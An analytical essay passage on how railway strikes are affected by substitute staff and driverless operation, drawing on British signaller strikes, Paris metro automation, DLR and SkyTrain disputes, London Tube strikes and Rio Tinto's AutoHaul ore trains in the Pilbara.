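The stand-in signallers were managers, former signallers who had moved to other jobs, and staff specially trained for emergencies. None belonged to the RMT, and Network Rail had asked them all in advance whether they would cross a picket line. Some had regular jobs dealing with incidents, so a serious fault could have taken them away from the signals when the railway most needed them there. Andrew Haines, then Network Rail's chief executive, said it would be unfair to give them a full timetable on their first day back. Trains were therefore further apart than usual, even on lines that were open.

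Network Rail could not have hired many more signallers from outside. The government responded to the strike by proposing to let agencies supply workers to cover for strikers. In the Transport Committee's *Rail strikes* (2022), Network Rail's chief negotiator, Tim Shoveller, told MPs that this would make little difference because there is no agency market for signallers. He thought it might allow one railway company to lend managers to another.

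The RMT complained that the substitutes were causing safety incidents and that the regulator was ignoring them. In a guide for its safety representatives, it said that some employers had refused to show them the risk assessments for strike days, partly on the grounds that the union did not represent the people doing the work. The union replied that its members worked alongside the substitutes and later took over trains the substitutes had prepared, so a mistake on a strike day could injure someone the next morning. That seems reasonable, but the guide doesn't describe any of the incidents, so it is hard to tell how serious they were.

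The guide also reprints part of a reply from Ian Prosser, director of railway safety at the regulator, ORR. Inspectors had checked the contingency signallers' training, which included time in signal boxes and on simulators, and thought it adequate for the reduced service. Network Rail graded each person by competence, and the grade determined how complex a location they could work and what percentage of its normal traffic they could handle.

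Prosser wrote this on 17 June, four days before the first strike, so it can't be used to rebut complaints about what happened during the strikes. ORR's *Regulator will monitor safety and passenger info through strikes* (2022) repeated in August that ORR was content with Network Rail's plans. In May 2023 ORR's chief executive, John Larkinson, told MPs that inspectors made spot checks on strike days and followed up issues the unions raised. He said the railway should be as safe on strike days as on ordinary days if employers assessed their substitutes properly. The grading system suggests that ORR and Network Rail took the risk seriously, but it also limited how many trains the substitutes could run.

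### The signal workers' strike of 1994

The 1994 strikes show what can happen when substitutes have longer to practise. Railtrack, then the state-owned company in charge of the track and signals, employed about 4,600 RMT members in signal boxes. They held one-day and later two-day stoppages from June to September. Clement and Bennett (1994), in *The Rail Dispute*, reported that virtually all the members obeyed the second strike call, and that supervisors kept about 1,000 trains running, twice as many as a week earlier.

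The service kept improving. The figures below come from Clement and Bennett and from later reports in The Independent, including Clement and Arlidge's *Railtrack and union clash over strike figures* (1994) and *BR to run 8,000 trains* (1994).

| Stoppage | Trains run | Share of the normal 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First, June | About 500 | 3% |
| Second, June | About 1,000 | 7% |
| Fourth, July | 1,700 | 11% |
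| Fifth, July | About 3,000 | 20% |
| Thirteenth, August | Disputed | 45% (Railtrack) or one-third (RMT) |
| Nineteenth, September | 8,000 planned | 53% |

Railtrack could hardly have replaced many signal boxes in those roughly fourteen weeks, so the improvement must have come from the people operating them. A spokesman attributed the early gains to using existing staff more efficiently. The RMT complained that Railtrack was forcing managers to work in boxes they weren't qualified to operate and offering "crash courses" to non-union staff. Supervisors who belonged to the RMT voted not to join the strike, which another report in The Independent describes as a boost to Railtrack's confidence.

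Some strikers also went back to work. In August, Railtrack claimed that 599 signal workers were on duty, 342 of them RMT members. The union replied that 98% of its members were still out. Even if Railtrack was right, more than nine in ten members were on strike, yet between a third and almost half of the trains ran. By September, enough strikers had returned for Railtrack to promise a normal timetable between Paddington and Plymouth, according to The Independent's *Rail chiefs claim progress* (1994).

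The safety argument was much the same as in 2022. Railtrack sent home five supervisors in Scotland. The union said they had refused to work with colleagues they thought unqualified, while Railtrack said they had refused to do their normal duties. The Health and Safety Executive, then the safety regulator, was satisfied with the company's checks. Jimmy Knapp, the RMT's general secretary, accepted that the substitutes could probably use the equipment, but doubted that all of them knew the local conditions.

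In 2022 Network Rail ran 20% of normal service on the first day, a level Railtrack took five stoppages to reach in 1994. Having fewer signal boxes must have helped. If about ten had closed each year since the early 1990s, as Global Railway Review reports, there would have been about 1,000 in 1994, compared with perhaps 500 or 600 in 2022. But service grew from 3% to 53% during the 1994 strike with almost the same boxes, so preparation probably explains more of the difference. Network Rail had trained its substitutes beforehand, while Railtrack seems to have trained some during the strike.

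The 2022 service doesn't seem to have kept growing in the same way, since Kelly still put it at about 20% when looking back on the whole round of strikes. Perhaps fewer strikers went back, or Network Rail thought its substitutes were already doing as much as they safely could.

Running more trains didn't give Railtrack a clear victory. A minister told Parliament that British Rail had lost £154 million in revenue (Hansard, 1994). *The payback* (Ash, 1994), an article in a socialist magazine, reported that the signal workers got a pay rise of at least 8% and shorter hours, and called the result a victory for them.

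Before the first strike in 2022, Network Rail offered a 2% pay rise, plus two increases of half a per cent tied to productivity. Three weeks after the strike it offered 4%, with more to follow. Shoveller told MPs that progress in talks about maintenance work had made this affordable, and that the strike had only made a deal harder. He would presumably have said this even if the strike had forced the higher offer, but the talks had in fact progressed, so the strike may not fully explain the increase.

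### Fewer signallers, fewer substitutes

Centralization has so far added little to the traffic that each British signaller controls. In 1994 there were about 3.3 daily trains for every striking signaller, and in 2022 there were four for every signaller. Most of the planned job cuts had not happened by then. If Network Rail ever gets down to 1,500 or 2,000 signallers, there will be 10 to 13 daily trains for each of them at the 2022 level of traffic.

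But 1,500 to 2,000 signallers would fill only 300 to 400 posts at a time. The roughly 500 substitutes who could open half the network for one shift in 2022 could then open all of it for one shift. Under the grading system, however, many of them might be allowed to handle only a fraction of the normal traffic in such large areas. With fewer signalling jobs, Network Rail would also have fewer former signallers to use as substitutes. Even so, a well-prepared employer would probably gain more from centralization than the strikers would, at least in a short dispute.

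Drivers are harder to replace than signallers, because running 4,500 trains takes thousands of people who can drive them. When drivers went on strike in 1995, a report in The Independent contrasted the small number of former drivers available with the managers who had filled in for signallers the year before.

### The minimum service law

The government tried to make some of the strikers do the work of the substitutes. Under the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023, an employer facing a strike could send the union a work notice naming the staff it needed to provide a minimum service. The UK Government's *Strikes minimum service levels passenger railway services regulations 2023 guidance* explains how this applied to passenger trains. For signalling, the regulations listed priority routes to be kept open from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. These were nearly the same lines that Network Rail had opened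 during the strikes, but they were to stay open five hours longer each day.

This would have affected signallers more than almost anyone else. A train company told to run some of its trains could let the drivers it didn't need strike, but an open route needs all its signallers. The law could therefore have come close to banning signallers on the priority routes from striking during the day. Signallers on rural branches would have kept the right to strike but could have disrupted very little. A report by the UK Parliament's Transport Committee similarly warned that some specialised staff would have to work on more strike days than other staff.

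No employer had issued a work notice under the law by October 2024, on the railways or in any of the other services covered, according to the UK Government's *Impact assessment repeal strikes minimum service levels act 2023*. Some employers doubted that the law would work for them, or worried about their relations with staff. Network Rail had settled its dispute by May 2023, before the rail regulations existed, so it had no signallers' strike to use them on. Scotland's first minister had promised that the Scottish Government would never issue a notice.

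Parliament repealed the Act through the Employment Rights Act 2025, effective 18 December that year (NHS Employers, *Employment Rights Act 2025 now law*, 2025). In a signallers' strike, Network Rail again has to rely on managers and other staff agreeing to fill in, and it can't be sure they will. When the white-collar union TSSA balloted its members at Network Rail over pay and job security, control and supervisory staff voted to strike, and senior managers missed the legal threshold by less than 2%.

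## Driverless metro lines during strikes: Paris and elsewhere

An unattended metro doesn't need replacement drivers during a strike, and no railway has thousands of them in reserve. Paris has had an unattended line since 1998. When its transport workers went on strike over pensions in 2019, two metro lines ran without drivers, while the rest still had a driver on every train. This is probably about as close as a real city will come to an experiment on drivers' leverage.

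### How a train runs with nobody on board

Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* describes the equipment that replaced the drivers on the city's oldest line. A train gets from one station to the next roughly like this:

1. The train reports its position by radio to computers that keep track of every train on the line.
2. The computers work out how far it can go before it gets too close to the train in front. The line still has separate sections of track, but the system can shorten them to let trains run closer together.
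3. Equipment on board controls the speed and stops the train with its doors opposite the doors in the platform screens.
4. Both sets of doors open, then close after a set time that the control room can change.

Drivers also watch the track, look after passengers and deal with breakdowns. The platform screens keep people off the track, which removes most of the need to watch it. Cameras and an alarm in every car help controllers in the control room look after passengers. When a passenger sets off the alarm, the controllers see a picture of that car and can speak to the people in it. If the train is moving, it carries on to the next station, where staff can reach it more easily.

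Breakdowns are harder to handle from a control room. On a line with drivers, controllers can see where a train has stopped but depend largely on the driver to find out why. On the driverless Line 1, RATP, which runs the Paris metro, placed mobile teams every four or five stations to reach trains in trouble. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a set of RATP slides published by the region's transport authority, lists 16 line assistants and 42 supervisors who joined the staff doing this work. If one post takes about five people to cover, as in a signal box, these 58 people would fill about 12 posts, or two at each location. The supervisors needed 111 to 144 days of training, so RATP could not have replaced them quickly.

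Driverless metro lines also follow the fail-safe principle, so the system brakes trains whenever it can't interpret a situation. When in doubt, operators in the control room similarly cut the current to the line, then lift the safety locks one at a time. A few people in the control room can therefore stop every train on the line.

In Île-de-France Mobilités' *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012), RATP's project managers report that the old system caused frequent short delays, while the new one caused rare but usually long ones. An unattended line's need for staff can be hard to see until a train gets stuck. The line also needs people in the stations, depots and workshops, though it could probably run for some days without the workshop staff.

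### Converting Line 1

RATP designed Line 14 from the start to run trains with no staff on board. According to an account published by the École de Paris du management, a French management forum, manufacturers such as Matra Transport wanted to try the technology on a major line in a major city for the first time, and RATP agreed.

Line 1 was a harder case because it had opened in 1900, carried 750,000 passengers a day and had to stay open during the conversion. RATP's board approved the project in 2004, and the heavy construction lasted from September 2007 to April 2011. In November 2011 eight unattended trains began carrying passengers, running between trains that still had drivers. RATP planned to run the line without drivers at night from March 2012, at weekends from July and all the time from December.

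The project cost about €600 million, including €400 million for new trains and €150 million for control and communications. The rest went on platform doors. It is debatable whether the full cost of the trains should count as a cost of automation, because RATP moved the old ones to Line 4. They were little more than 20 years old and replaced even older trains there.

About 250 drivers worked on Line 1, and RATP began negotiating with the unions in 2007. Drivers could move to another line or retrain for a more senior job in the control centre or the stations. Older drivers could stay until the changeover and then retire. The process took three agreements and two amendments. By February 2012, 95% of the line's drivers had recently qualified, and RATP intended to move them elsewhere as the new trains arrived.

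The drivers were in a strong position to bargain because, for about a year, Line 1 needed both them and the new system, and a strike would have taken most of the trains off the busiest line in Paris. Like the American telegraphers and the dispatchers in Atlanta, they seem to have used their leverage to protect their careers. Once the last of them had left, drivers could no longer stop Line 1. RATP had added about one person to its mobile staff for every four drivers the line no longer needed.

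### Two lines open

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron wanted to merge France's 42 pension schemes into one. RATP's workers had a lot to lose, since they retired at 55½ on average, compared with 63 in the private sector. On 13 September they held Paris's most severe transport strike in 12 years. The Irish Times' *French transport workers fire ‘opening shot’ against pension reform* reported that ten metro lines shut completely and only Lines 1 and 14 functioned. The newspaper counted 12 lines, but the metro had 14 main lines and two short ones (3bis and 7bis), so a few others presumably ran a limited service.

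An open-ended strike began on 5 December. The Local's *Strikes in France continue on Friday but Paris transport turmoil eases...slightly* (2019) listed the expected service on every line for 13 December, the ninth day. By then most of the other lines had trains that drove themselves with a driver on board, as Île-de-France Mobilités' *The automation of a metro line in 8 questions* explains. Putting the two sources together gives this picture:

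| Lines | How the trains ran | Service on 13 December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 14 | Unattended | Normal, very crowded |
| 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 | Automatic driving, with a driver on board | Reduced, rush hours only |
| 2, 5, 6, 12 and 13 | Automatic driving, with a driver on board | None |
| 3bis, 7bis and 10 | Driven by hand | None |

Automatic driving didn't keep a line open if each train still needed a driver to work the doors and start it. Five lines of this kind were shut, as were the three where drivers did everything by hand. The six that opened presumably had enough drivers at work to run some rush-hour trains.

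The strike weakened slowly. On Saturday 28 December six lines were still completely closed, and the next day almost nothing ran except the two driverless lines, according to DW's *French strikes throw holiday travel into chaos* (2019).

The reform also threatened the pensions of people in the control rooms and stations of Lines 1 and 14, so it is less obvious why those lines had enough staff. One likely reason is that they had far fewer posts to fill. An ordinary line loses a train for every driver who stays away, but a few supervisors willing to work could keep a driverless line running, at least if nothing serious went wrong.

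The drivers were also unusually well organised. *Conducteur electrique*, a French study of their work, describes them as a pivotal group in RATP's pay structure. They earned as much as the first grade of supervisors and had their own independent union. When RATP removed drivers from a line, it cut many posts and also removed the group best able to act together.

### How much of the city two lines could carry

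Line 1 carried 171 million passengers in 2011, about 12% of the roughly 1.4 billion a year that TransportXtra's *Paris metro sets the pace* gives for the whole metro. Line 14 carried about two-thirds as many people a day as Line 1, or another 8%. Together, the two lines normally carried roughly a fifth of the metro's passengers.

The two driverless lines could carry more than usual in an emergency. On 9 January 2012 an incident shut down the RER A, a suburban railway that runs close to Line 1 through central Paris. Line 1 carried a million people that day, a third more than usual. For part of the evening it ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16, and RATP didn't have to find a driver for each extra train. If both lines had carried a third more than usual during the strike, they would have handled about 27% of the metro's normal load.

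That is probably the upper limit, because many Line 1 passengers normally start or finish their journey on another line. Those who lived near a closed line had to reach Line 1 some other way.

### What the strikers won

By late December the government had offered concessions to most of the sectors on strike, although it said it would not give way on the special pension schemes. In January 2020 the prime minister, Edouard Philippe, provisionally withdrew the plan to make people work until 64 for a full pension, and most metro drivers went back to work later that month. The bill was still in parliament when the pandemic arrived in March, and the government shelved it.

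The victory didn't last. In 2023 a new law raised the minimum retirement age to 64 and closed RATP's special scheme to new recruits.

The driverless lines probably had little effect on the outcome in 2020. About 80% of trains across the country were not running in mid-December, according to The Local, and a poll found that 54% of people supported the unions' protest. Lines 1 and 14 must have made the strike easier to bear for people who lived and worked near them, but four-fifths of the metro's passengers normally used other lines. If the driverless lines had carried half the passengers, the government could perhaps have waited longer.

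### Paris after the strikes

RATP's next conversion was Line 4, the second busiest. The decision dates from 2013, well before the pension strikes. Railway Gazette puts the cost at €480 million for 14 kilometres. Unattended trains ran alongside trains with drivers from September 2022 until the last driver left in December 2023. Line 14 is now three times its original length.

Line 4 carries about 700,000 passengers a day. Line 14 carried 820,000 a day in early 2026, according to *Libérer tout le potentiel du métro automatique*, a study by RATP's international subsidiary, RATP Dev. If Line 1 still carries about 750,000, unattended lines now carry somewhat more than a third of the metro's passengers, up from a fifth in 2019.

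Line 13 is the next line to be automated. The transport authority made the decision in 2022, and RATP gave Siemens the contract in August 2025. The new system should start between late 2032 and 2035. Jean Castex, then RATP's chief executive, also proposed automating Lines 7 and 8.

The largest change will come from the Grand Paris Express, four new unattended lines through the suburbs with 200 kilometres of track. RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026) gives 2027 as the opening date for the first part of Line 15 and quotes a forecast of two to three million passengers a day across the four lines. If that forecast is right and Line 13 is ready on time, unattended lines could carry about 60% of the metro's passengers by the second half of the 2030s. A drivers' strike like the one in 2019 would then affect a minority of passengers.

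The new lines may also divide the workforce. A consortium of RATP Dev, the train manufacturer Alstom and the Singaporean company ComfortDelGro will operate and maintain the southern section of Line 15. Staff on that section will presumably bargain with the consortium, which would make it harder for them to act together with workers on the older lines.

Drivers on those older lines will keep their leverage for a long time, though. Île-de-France Mobilités says converting a line while keeping it open takes about ten years, because the platforms, emergency exits, power supply and signals need work as well as the trains.

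### Strikes on lines without drivers

The Docklands Light Railway (DLR) in London has never had conventional drivers. On 3 November 2015, members of the RMT union began a 48-hour strike against KeolisAmey Docklands, which had operated the railway since December 2014. Transport for London's bulletin *Update on DLR services affected by RMT strike action* (2015) reported no service anywhere on the network. The World Socialist Web Site (2015) called it the first strike to close the railway completely since it opened in 1987.

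The closure was not quite complete. On the second evening, a few trains were running between Canning Town and Prince Regent, three stops apart, according to TfL's *Advice for customers during DLR strike* (2015). RMT London Calling's *RMT confirms new series of strikes on Docklands Light Railway* (2015), however, claims that the strike shut the railway for its whole duration.

The DLR is a poor test of unattended running because its train attendants could probably have shut it down on their own. Other staff may also have been absent, though. When the RMT announced more strikes for 2016, it called out staff in every grade, so it is hard to tell whose absence mattered most.

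During another 48-hour strike in March 2018, the company opened two short sections. TfL's *Advice to DLR passengers during 48hr strike* (2018) warned that trains would probably stop at 4 pm because of staff numbers. This looks like Network Rail's problem in 2022, when it had enough substitutes for one shift but not two.

Vancouver's SkyTrain is a better test because its trains normally run with no staff on board. In December 2019, while Lines 1 and 14 were carrying the crowds in Paris, about 900 SkyTrain workers threatened a three-day strike on the Expo and Millennium lines. They included control room operators, station attendants and maintenance staff, all in one union, CUPE 7000. The transport authority told passengers to expect no trains on either line. The two sides reached a deal a few hours before the strike would have affected the morning service, so nobody found out whether managers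 could have run the trains.

The striking drivers in Paris were numerous and well organised. They could close most of the metro, but not Lines 1 and 14, which run without drivers. In Vancouver, one union represented nearly everyone needed to run two driverless lines. An unattended line can therefore run easily through a drivers' strike but still be vulnerable to a strike by its own staff. How strike-proof such a line is depends on which union its control room operators belong to and whether enough managers can do the operators' jobs.

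### London in 2026

At noon on 26 November 2026, London Underground drivers in the RMT began a 24-hour strike, the first of eight. Transport for London (TfL) wants to introduce a four-day week, which it calls voluntary. According to RMT's *Tube drivers' strike to go ahead*, drivers would lose protections whether they chose to work four days or five.

The union has about 1,800 drivers in the dispute, and 89% of those who voted supported more strikes, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *London Underground train drivers strike to defend terms and conditions* (2026). By starting the strikes at noon, drivers could disrupt two working days while losing one day's pay. Carey (2026), in *London hit by first of eight Tube strikes*, expected problems on both the Thursday and the Friday.

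Xinhua's *Tube drivers in London begin 24-hour strike* (2026) shows notices that the Central line was suspended and an almost empty platform on the Metropolitan line, which was running a reduced service. Some lines could still run trains probably because many Tube drivers belong to ASLEF, a different union from the one on strike.

Trains on the Central line already drive themselves between stations, according to The Independent's *The strike-proof Docklands Light Railway has gone on strike*. The line still closed during a strike, as the semi-automatic lines in Paris did.

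Tube strikes often lead to calls for driverless trains. The usual estimate of the cost is about £7 billion, from an internal TfL analysis that became public around 2020 and judged the idea poor value for money. The Paris conversions provide a rough check:

- Line 1 cost about €36 million per kilometre with its new trains, and €12 million without them.
- The Underground has about 400 kilometres of line, so the same prices would give a total of between €5 billion and €14 billion.

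The £7 billion estimate falls within that range, but most of the Paris spending was more than a decade ago, and London would probably be more difficult. Rail Engineer said the shallow lines resembled the Paris metro, but the deep ones would need "careful thought". Many of the deep lines' tunnels are barely wider than the trains, so passengers can't easily walk out beside a stopped train.

Even if TfL started converting lines to driverless operation now, the first converted line would probably not open until the mid-2030s. Threatening to replace drivers is therefore of little use in a dispute about next year's shifts. It might make a settlement harder, because drivers who expect to lose their jobs have less reason to compromise.

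### Washington and Los Angeles

Almost every American transit system still runs its trains with a driver or operator on board. Officials in Washington recently advanced a plan that could let computers fully control trains on the Metro's Red Line, and Los Angeles is reviewing the environmental effects of a new automated line under the Santa Monica Mountains. Both projects are years away and still face financial and technical problems, according to Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Honolulu already has an unattended line, which will be 19 miles long when complete.

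Washington's trains had some automatic features when the Metro opened 50 years ago. The Metro turned these off after a collision on the Red Line killed nine people in 2009. Investigators blamed poor maintenance of the signalling system that keeps trains apart. Randy Clarke, who runs the Metro, told the Associated Press that the fault was unrelated to automatic driving, but that the crash had "paralyzed" the Metro's plans for years. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in 2024 and to the other lines in 2025.

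The two plans would affect workers quite differently. Los Angeles would open a line that has never had drivers, so nobody would lose an existing job, but future strikers couldn't stop that line by refusing to drive. Washington would have to run trains with and without drivers together for a time, as Paris did on Line 1, with the cooperation of the people it was about to replace.

A driverless line can still fail to cover its costs. Jacksonville, Florida, will soon suspend its driverless Skyway indefinitely because of budget cuts.

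### Capacity, cost or weaker unions

Some politicians have been open about wanting driverless trains in order to weaken unions. In the summer of 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, said that London should stop being a prisoner of the unions and that driverless trains should be a condition of the government's financial rescue of Transport for London.

Operators give other reasons for automating lines. RATP said it automated Line 1 to improve service, and Stéphane Maillet of Île-de-France Mobilités told RATP Dev that the choice depends mainly on how complex a line is to operate and how much capacity it needs. The figures partly support them. Rail Engineer expected the shortest interval between trains on Line 1 to fall from 105 seconds to 85, which would allow about 24% more trains an hour. On Line 4, trains still run every 105 seconds at peak times although the system allows 85,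 so the extra capacity is largely unused. But Line 4 has become more reliable, with RATP now running 102% of the planned rush-hour service, up from 91%.

Savings on wages alone would not have justified converting Line 1. Suppose a driver cost RATP €60,000 a year, including pension contributions. Replacing 250 drivers with 58 extra mobile staff at the same cost per person would save about €11.5 million a year. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to repay the control system and platform doors, and more than 50 to repay the whole project. As with the machine at Fostoria, much of the return had to come from running more trains or running them more reliably.

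RATP Dev's study also cites an estimate by UITP that fully automated metros cost 15% to 30% less to run than conventional ones. The savings come from energy and better use of equipment as well as staff. RATP Dev sells its services to cities that want such metros, and UITP represents the industry, so both have an interest in high estimates of the savings. The study relies on interviews with more than 30 people in the industry and does not measure how often strikes stop automated lines.

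It does mention that automatic metros are less dependent on whether drivers are available. That covers sickness and unfilled vacancies as well as strikes, and Castex gave difficulty in recruiting drivers as one reason for automating Lines 7 and 8. RATP probably saw resistance to strikes as an added benefit, which may have mattered more to the politicians who approved the money. Drivers lose the same leverage whether RATP wanted to defeat a strike or to run a train every 85 seconds.

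## Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Western Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto runs ore trains with nobody on board in the Pilbara, a remote region in the north of Western Australia, and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres to the south. Its system, AutoHaul, was the first to run heavy freight trains over long distances without drivers. When a train gets stuck, the nearest person who can move it may be a long drive away across the desert, whereas RATP's mobile staff in Paris are at most a few stations from a stuck metro train.

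### The railway and its trains

In 2019 Rio Tinto's network had about 1,700 kilometres of track and linked 16 mines to ports at Dampier and Cape Lambert, according to the company's *Finding better ways to provide the materials the world needs*. A branch to a newer mine has since added 166 kilometres, RailAdvent reports. A typical train has three diesel locomotives and 240 wagons, is 2.5 kilometres long and weighs 28,000 tonnes, according to *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System* by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues. They work for Hitachi, whose rail business built the driverless system.

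A round trip averages 800 kilometres and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading, so each one used to need several drivers in turn. Taking them to and from trains mid-journey required almost 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year.

Rio Tinto announced the project in 2012, held the first trial in 2015 and ran the first trip with nobody on board in October 2017, according to *Rio Tinto Autohaul in the Pilbara* by Busson (2019), the president of the Mining and Energy Union in Western Australia. The national rail safety regulator accredited the system in May 2018. In July a driverless train took its first load of ore 280 kilometres to Cape Lambert, and by December Rio Tinto had installed the software across its fleet. The programme cost US$940 million (A$1.36 billion). Mining and Energy Union Queensland says it cost several hundred million dollars more and took several years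 longer than expected.

Yusuf and colleagues report that 98% of the equipped locomotives were running in autonomous mode and that the trains had covered more than 11 million kilometres without drivers.

### What replaced the driver's eyes

The railway has no fixed timetable, and a train can leave as soon as it is full. A controller in Perth sets its route. The train then receives a movement authority, which Hitachi says indicates whether the next section of line is clear and safe. AutoHaul uses the European standard for in-cab signalling, so the train receives this authority by radio, and an onboard computer drives it.

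Pilbara drivers also had to notice when something was wrong. Rio Tinto now uses several kinds of equipment for this. Trackside detectors check passing trains for faults, as they do in Florida. At the 42 level crossings that have warning equipment, lasers check for objects, and cameras and street lights let staff in Perth see what is there. Sensors on the train register a collision. Any of these can stop the train automatically, as can a critical equipment failure. A team of asset health evaluators in Perth follows each train's alarms throughout its journey and orders repairs.

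Cameras on the locomotives send live pictures to Perth, but none of the automatic triggers that Yusuf and colleagues list would detect a person or a cow on the line between crossings before the train hit it. The regulator, ONRSR, lists a study of forward-looking cameras that could tell such obstacles apart, and transponders that would make a train sound its horn and flash its lights before it reached people working on the track. Hitachi Rail's *What’s ahead for the study into AI and collision avoidance?* describes tests of two AI detection systems over about 10,000 kilometres. Even a good camera would often detect an obstacle too late for a 28,000-tonne train to stop.

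### When a train stops in the desert

Rio Tinto still needs drivers on the ground. Busson describes them sitting in remote hubs with little to do until a train needs resetting. A simple reset may take one person, but a serious breakdown takes many more.

The Mining and Energy Union's *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024) gives the workers' account of a collision. On the evening of 12 May 2024, a loaded autonomous train broke in two in the Chichester Ranges, leaving 222 wagons on the line. Drivers came from two depots, and another driver brought three relief locomotives from Cape Lambert. One driver took the front part of the train to the port. Shortly after midnight, six workers were at the northern end of the stranded wagons, preparing to couple them up, when a mayday warning came over the radio. About a quarter of an hour later, a second autonomous train ran into the southern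 end, but nobody was hurt.

The union believes a controller sent an "on-site" override to the wrong train, which had no driver to notice the mistake. The command was meant to let a recovery locomotive, with a driver in the cab, approach a disabled train. A supervisor had to approve it, and a driver who received it would have had 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on.

Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports that Rio Tinto suspended the override but said AutoHaul, its signalling and its operating procedures were safe. The company said nobody had been near the collision, and Trains describes the moving train as a recovery train, so the two sides disagreed even about basic facts. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports that by July the national transport safety investigator had decided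 not to pursue the case, while the rail regulator was still investigating.

If the union is right, the collision was an exception to the protection that interlockings normally give. A railway needs some way to relax that protection so that one train can reach another to rescue it. A driver used to provide an extra check during such a rescue. On AutoHaul, the remaining check was a supervisor working for the same control centre.

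Control room staff can wreck a train on a railway with drivers too. BHP, Rio Tinto's rival, also controls its Pilbara trains from Perth. In November 2018 one of them ran away while its driver was out of the cab, after a gang sent to help had started putting handbrakes on the wrong train. It travelled more than 90 kilometres before staff in Perth derailed it on purpose, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019). BHP had moved its control room far from the track but kept its drivers. Moving the control room and removing drivers are separate changes that affect workers' leverage differently.

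### Which jobs went and which moved

Neither the company nor the union says how many drivers' jobs AutoHaul removed, but the number at stake can be estimated. IndustriALL's *Historic Collective Pact Takes Root for Rio Trainmen in Australia* (2011) counts about 400 train drivers and car examiners (wagon inspectors). Rio Tinto's 221 AutoHaul-equipped locomotives could pull about 73 trains, with three locomotives per train. Keeping one driver on every train at all times would take about five people per train, or 365 drivers. BHP had about 500 drivers in 2023. Based on these figures, a fully crewed Rio Tinto railway would probably need between 300 and 500 drivers today.

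| Work | Who did it before | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Driving between mine and port | Drivers | Computer on board |
| Watching for faults on the train | Drivers | Health evaluators in Perth |
| Setting routes | Controllers | Controllers in Perth |
| Shunting and recovering trains | Drivers | Drivers based in the Pilbara |

National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* quotes Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, as saying that the idea was for nobody to lose their job. Many drivers were old, some left because the work was changing, and the company ended up focusing on keeping enough drivers for shunting and recovery.

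Busson called the aim of avoiding forced redundancies admirable, but told a miners' conference in Chile that workers suspected the company of using discipline to push people out. The union had fought an unprecedented number of unfair dismissal cases in two years. Both accounts could be true, since a company can lose many drivers without making any redundant. Figures for resignations and dismissals would be needed to tell which mattered more.

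Savings on wages alone would not have justified the project. If each driver cost US$200,000 a year and Rio Tinto could do without all 365, it would save $73 million a year and take about 13 years to recover its money. In practice it kept some of the drivers, so the saving would be smaller. Busson values the ore on one train at about $3 million, so one extra train a day would deliver ore worth about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what the system cost. That is revenue rather than profit, and the mines and ports would have to handle the extra ore, but it fits Yusuf and colleagues' explanation that Rio Tinto wanted more capacity and shorter journeys.

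### A union with little to stop

Rio Tinto's drivers had only recently won the right to bargain together when the company announced AutoHaul. IndustriALL describes 18 years of Rio Tinto trying to keep unions out, followed by 18 months of negotiations. In August 2011 the drivers and car examiners approved their first collective agreement, with 82% in favour. Rio Tinto had signed a framework agreement with the signalling supplier in November 2010, nine months before the vote, so its announcement six months after the vote was probably not a response to the collective agreement.

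Like the American telegraphers, the union asked for better treatment of the people affected rather than a veto. Busson wanted early retraining, voluntary redundancy, bonuses and decent facilities at the hubs. To keep jobs in the mining regions, he also wanted companies to put control centres there instead of in distant cities. This could also have helped workers to act together, because controllers in Perth may never meet the drivers whose strike they would have to support.

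There seem to be no reports of a strike by AutoHaul's controllers or maintainers, although a brief overtime ban might not have made the news. In theory, the controllers seem to have a great deal of leverage. Busson said in 2019 that Pilbara ore brought in about two-thirds of Rio Tinto's global profits, and much of it would stop moving if nobody set the routes. But the controllers' supervisors work in the same operation and could presumably staff some of the control desks.

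Australian law also forbids employees covered by an agreement from striking before its nominal expiry date. The current rail agreement runs to March 2028, according to FairWorkMate's *Rio Tinto Iron Ore*.

If the drivers in the hubs stopped work, the trains would keep running until one broke down, and on double track others might get past it for a while. After the 2024 collision, reopening just one of the two tracks took four days, even with everybody at work. A drivers' strike that would once have stopped the ore within a shift might now take days to have much effect, much like a strike by maintenance staff. Rio Tinto's fallback of running the trains by hand has also become weaker. The company proposed to keep drivers in practice on simulators, which Busson thought inadequate for work with real safety risks, and it might not have enough drivers if AutoHaul failed as a whole.

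BHP's train drivers still have leverage because they can stop the trains by striking. In October 2023 they voted for industrial action after almost two years of talks about pay and rosters, and Mining and Energy Union (2023) called the result a strong message to the company. BHP's port workers are also well placed, since the company ships some $80 million worth of ore a day through Port Hedland. But when about 150 of the more than 800 workers there struck in August 2026, BHP said that it was still loading ships on the second day, according to MarineLink's *BHP Port Unions Strike at Port Hedland* (2026).

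### Why it worked in the Pilbara

Rio Tinto owns the mines, track, trains and port terminals, so it could fit every locomotive with the same equipment and decide when the trains would run. An open freight network has to accept trains from different companies and fit them between passenger services, and an operator gains much less from new equipment if the train in front has older equipment.

The trains are also nearly identical. The future improvements that Yusuf and colleagues list include software that could handle two locomotives instead of three, locomotives spread along the train, and wagons of different weights. An ordinary freight railway deals with such differences every day. Even with uniform trains, the driving has not been perfect. The union blames the 2024 break on too much power over the top of a hill and says such incidents happen regularly there.

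Few people go near the track. The 42 crossings with warning equipment average one every 40 kilometres, and Costa counted another 61 that the public cannot use. Rio Tinto could therefore afford lasers, cameras and lighting at each of the busier crossings. The whole programme cost about US$550,000 per kilometre, far less than the €12 million per kilometre that RATP spent on Line 1, excluding trains.

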